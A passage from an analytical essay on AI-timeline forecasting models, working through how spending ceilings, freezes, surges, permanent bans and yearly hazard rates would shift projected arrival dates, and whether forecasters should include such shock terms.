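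**A spending ceiling** weakens both kinds of event. Without any disruption, the ceiling in this example delays the crossing date from 11 years to 12.2, because spending slows after year 8. A five-year freeze mostly postpones growth that the ceiling would have stopped anyway. A surge reaches the ceiling in year 4 but does not bring the crossing date forward. But if the mobilization also raised the ceiling tenfold, the AI would arrive almost three years earlier. So in Cotra's model, how much a state is willing to spend on a government project can matter more than how quickly it starts.

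The timing of a panic also matters. If spending stopped growing for five years *after* reaching the ceiling, the loss would be only 3 percentage points of growth a year, which would delay the projected date by about three months. An actual fall in spending would delay it more.

Algorithmic progress can lengthen or shorten the delay caused by a spending freeze. If it depends on compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model, the freeze slows two of the three components and delays the crossing by 2.5 years. But with the threefold yearly gains that Astral Codex Ten reports, the crossing takes 5.5 years instead of 11, and the freeze delays it by half as much. Cotra's error about algorithms therefore changed the timeline by more years than a five-year spending freeze would.

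**Automation feedback** changes the amount of effective compute lost more than it changes the delay. In the last row of the table, AI begins to speed up its own development halfway to the requirement. The early freeze postpones that point and everything after it by 1.7 years. The freeze itself removed only 0.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, but in the year when the AI would originally have arrived, effective compute is 1.2 orders of magnitude below its undisturbed path. Someone who compared the two paths only in that year could think that the shock had doubled in size, although the delay had stayed the same.

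A shock can cause less delay if it comes late. Once automation supplies half of all growth, freezing the 28% from human spending removes only a sixth of each year's growth instead of a third. But a complete halt still causes a delay as long as the halt itself, however fast AI was progressing.

### A yearly chance that progress stops for good

These calculations describe events that a forecaster already knows will happen. If an event might instead end AI development for good, at a constant hazard rate h, the chance of reaching year t without it is e^(−ht), the continuous version of (1 − h)^t. A modeller multiplies the probability of arrival in each year by that year's chance of survival, then adds up the results:

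P(arrival by year T) = ∫ f(t) × e^(−ht) dt, from 0 to T

Here f(t) is the forecast's original probability of arrival around year t. With an illustrative hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of survival is about 80% over 11 years and 53% over 32 years, the time from Cotra's 2020 report to her model's median date of 2052.

The following results come from applying the same rate to the model's published probabilities, counting from 2020 and treating arrivals in each period as if they occurred at its midpoint.

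| Year | Original probability of arrival by then | With a 2% yearly chance of a permanent stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 7% |
| 2050 | 47% | 33% |
| 2100 | 78% | 44% |

The forecast for 2030 hardly changes, but the probability no longer reaches 50% this century, so there is no median date. Multiplying 78% by the chance of surviving all 80 years would give the wrong figure for 2100, because it would count AI that arrives in 2035 only if it also survived until 2100. The result would be 16%, lower than the 26% that the same method gives for 2050, but the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later.

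Including a hazard changes long timelines more than short ones. Epoch AI's interactive model has a median of 2029, about three years away, and a 2% annual hazard leaves a 94% chance of reaching that date without a shock. In 2025, Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and the same hazard leaves a 67% chance. Two forecasters who agreed about the risk of war would still have to adjust their forecasts by different amounts if their timelines differed.

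This conclusion depends on the risk accumulating with time. The risk of a natural pandemic roughly does, but the risk of a ban may depend more on what AI can do, as the June order suggests. If each order of magnitude of progress brings a 5% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of crossing four orders of magnitude without one is 81%, whether that takes 11 years or 32. Expecting AI soon is therefore a reason to ignore much of the risk from natural disasters, but not the risk from regulation.

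**A delay** moves probability to later dates instead of removing it. Suppose the 2% hazard applies to a five-year halt, and that without one the AI would arrive in exactly 32 years. The chance of no halt is 53%, of one halt about 34%, and of two or more about 14%. Because a halt is less likely than not, the median date doesn't move. The average date moves by 3.2 years, compared with 1.1 years for an AI due in 11 years.

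If the same events were permanent, there would be a 47% chance that the AI never arrived. A modeller who has estimated the probability of "a major war" still needs to decide how much of it comes from wars that would end AI development permanently. Most wars would not do that, but human extinction would, and a treaty might if every later government kept it. If such outcomes had a combined hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding them for 32 years would be 97%. Whether a model treats an event as a pause or a permanent stop can therefore affect the forecast more than the event's probability does.

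### Whether to include a shock term

The main argument for leaving shocks out is that a conditional forecast is easier to understand and test. If AI arrives late after a war, that doesn't refute a forecast that assumed peace, and researchers can still check its figures for chips and algorithms. Readers can also combine the forecast with their own view of the war risk. If the modeller has already mixed that risk into the growth rates, readers can't separate it out.

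Another reason to leave regulation out of a forecast meant to inform it is that officials may want to know what will happen if they do nothing. If a forecast puts AI later because officials will probably act, the later date may lead them to relax and not act, making the forecast's assumption wrong. Including the chance of natural disasters such as volcanic eruptions does not cause this problem, because the forecast does not affect whether eruptions happen.

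**Base rates** are a more serious difficulty. Governments have never banned AI development worldwide, so forecasters have no past frequency to use. If an event has not happened in n years, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts its chance next year at 1/(n + 2). This gives 1.4% counting from 1956, when a summer workshop launched AI as a research field, and 12.5% counting from 2020. If these annual rates stayed constant, the chance of avoiding a ban for 11 years would be 86% with the 1956 start and 23% with the 2020 start. The rule does not determine which starting year is right.

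Even shocks that have happened before can be poor guides to future ones. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the critic who saw no slowdown in AI after earlier financial crises conceded that cuts in capital spending might start to matter once the best models became extremely expensive. Those models now depend on data centres that cost far more than AI research did in 2008, so the lack of a slowdown after several earlier crises is less reassuring than it seems.

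Double counting disruptions causes a fairly small error. Suppose a disruption halves growth in one year out of ten. A trend fitted to those ten years will understate undisturbed growth by 5%. If the modeller then adds a separate term for the same disruptions, the projection deducts that 5% twice. In the 11-year example, the second deduction adds about seven months to the timeline.

A shock term for severe events would not double count them, because a trend that has continued to the present cannot include a permanent stop. A worldwide ban, a war that destroyed most chip factories or human extinction would have left the trend much lower, or left nobody to measure it. Double counting is therefore a reason to leave out only mild recessions and ordinary supply problems, which matter least.

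The first reason to include shocks is that they can affect decisions, such as the funding choices that Cotra built her model to inform. Suppose a foundation is considering a programme that will be useful only if transformative AI arrives by 2050. The illustrative hazard lowers the chance of that from 47% to 33%, which reduces the programme's expected value by about 30%.

The kind of shock matters here too, and a single figure for "disruption" would hide it. If the 2% consisted of catastrophes that would also end the foundation's work on malaria and education, all its long-term programmes would lose value together and their ranking might not change. A permanent ban on AI would reduce the value of only the AI programme.

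Leaving shocks out also makes a forecast too certain, and the direction of the error depends on the date. Suppose a model puts AI exactly 11 years away, but the true chances of the five-year surge in spending and the five-year freeze are 10% each. The model's probability of arrival is 0% within 10 years, when it should be 10%, and 100% within 12 years, when it should be 90%. A note that the model "ignores delays" would address only the error in the 12-year figure.

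The base-rate problem alone does not justify leaving shocks out, because anyone who treats a conditional forecast as an overall one is assuming that the probability of a shock is zero. A forecaster can admit that Laplace's lower figure for a ban, 1.4%, is little better than a guess and still think it closer to the truth than zero.

A separate layer on top of the model would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The modeller would publish the conditional forecast first, then list each event with a hazard rate, an expected length and the components it affects. Events that depend on AI progress would need a hazard rate that rises with capability. Readers could change any number or set it to zero and still see the original forecast. For a forecast only a few years ahead, better data on algorithms would probably improve accuracy more than this layer would. A forecast several decades ahead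 also depends on whether governments will allow the research, which can't be learned from better data on algorithms.

### Whether upward events get better treatment

The models' equations treat mobilization differently from war damage and bans. Mobilization helps set a numerical input in two models and fits within the range of an input in a third. No model has an input based on war damage or a ban, and Davidson's "wake up" switch can only raise investment.

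The size of this advantage varies greatly, as the munitions evidence makes little difference to Davidson's result but Cotra's ceiling matters more. If she had not considered government megaprojects and had set the ceiling at 0.1% of US GDP, a tenth of the level she chose, effective compute would eventually have been one order of magnitude lower. Making up that difference takes about four years at the 59% growth rate that applies after spending levels off, and longer if chips and algorithms have also begun to level off by then. Her model has no allowance of similar size for events that slow AI down.

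Outside the equations, forecasters have mostly allowed for external events that slow AI down. Hobbhahn's adjusted weights in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Barnett's unconditional view in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' derailment factors all do this, and none of them allows for events that speed it up.

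The models make some allowance for mobilization and almost none for disruption, while the forecasters' overall judgments do the reverse. This does not show that modellers wanted early dates, since Davidson also left out a sudden jump in research budgets, and *GATE* says that ignoring AI's effect on technology outside AI may make its economic forecasts too cautious.

A simpler explanation is that mobilization is easier to quantify than a ban. Wartime factories and space programmes left figures for output and budgets, which a modeller can turn directly into a growth rate or a ceiling. A ban on a technology leaves no such figures, and its effect depends on how long it lasts and who obeys it. Forecasters who take bans seriously therefore tend to account for them by moving their predicted date later, and the reasoning behind that date is much harder to check than an equation.

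Building in investment first was also reasonable, because companies have a strong incentive to spend more when AI becomes more useful, while a government response was still largely speculative in 2023. That reasoning is weaker after June 2026, when a new AI capability led to a restriction within days. A model in which AI progress can only increase investment now leaves out a response that governments have already made.

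Even if setbacks and surges were equally likely, including them would change the average forecast. Suppose a disruption lasts until the AI arrives instead of ending after five years. The 11-year example becomes 16.4 years if spending never grows again, and 8.2 years if it grows twice as fast throughout. The setback adds about 5.5 years while the surge removes only about 2.7, because a setback delays the AI's arrival and therefore lasts longer. With a 10% chance of each, the median would stay at 11 years and the average would move about three months later.
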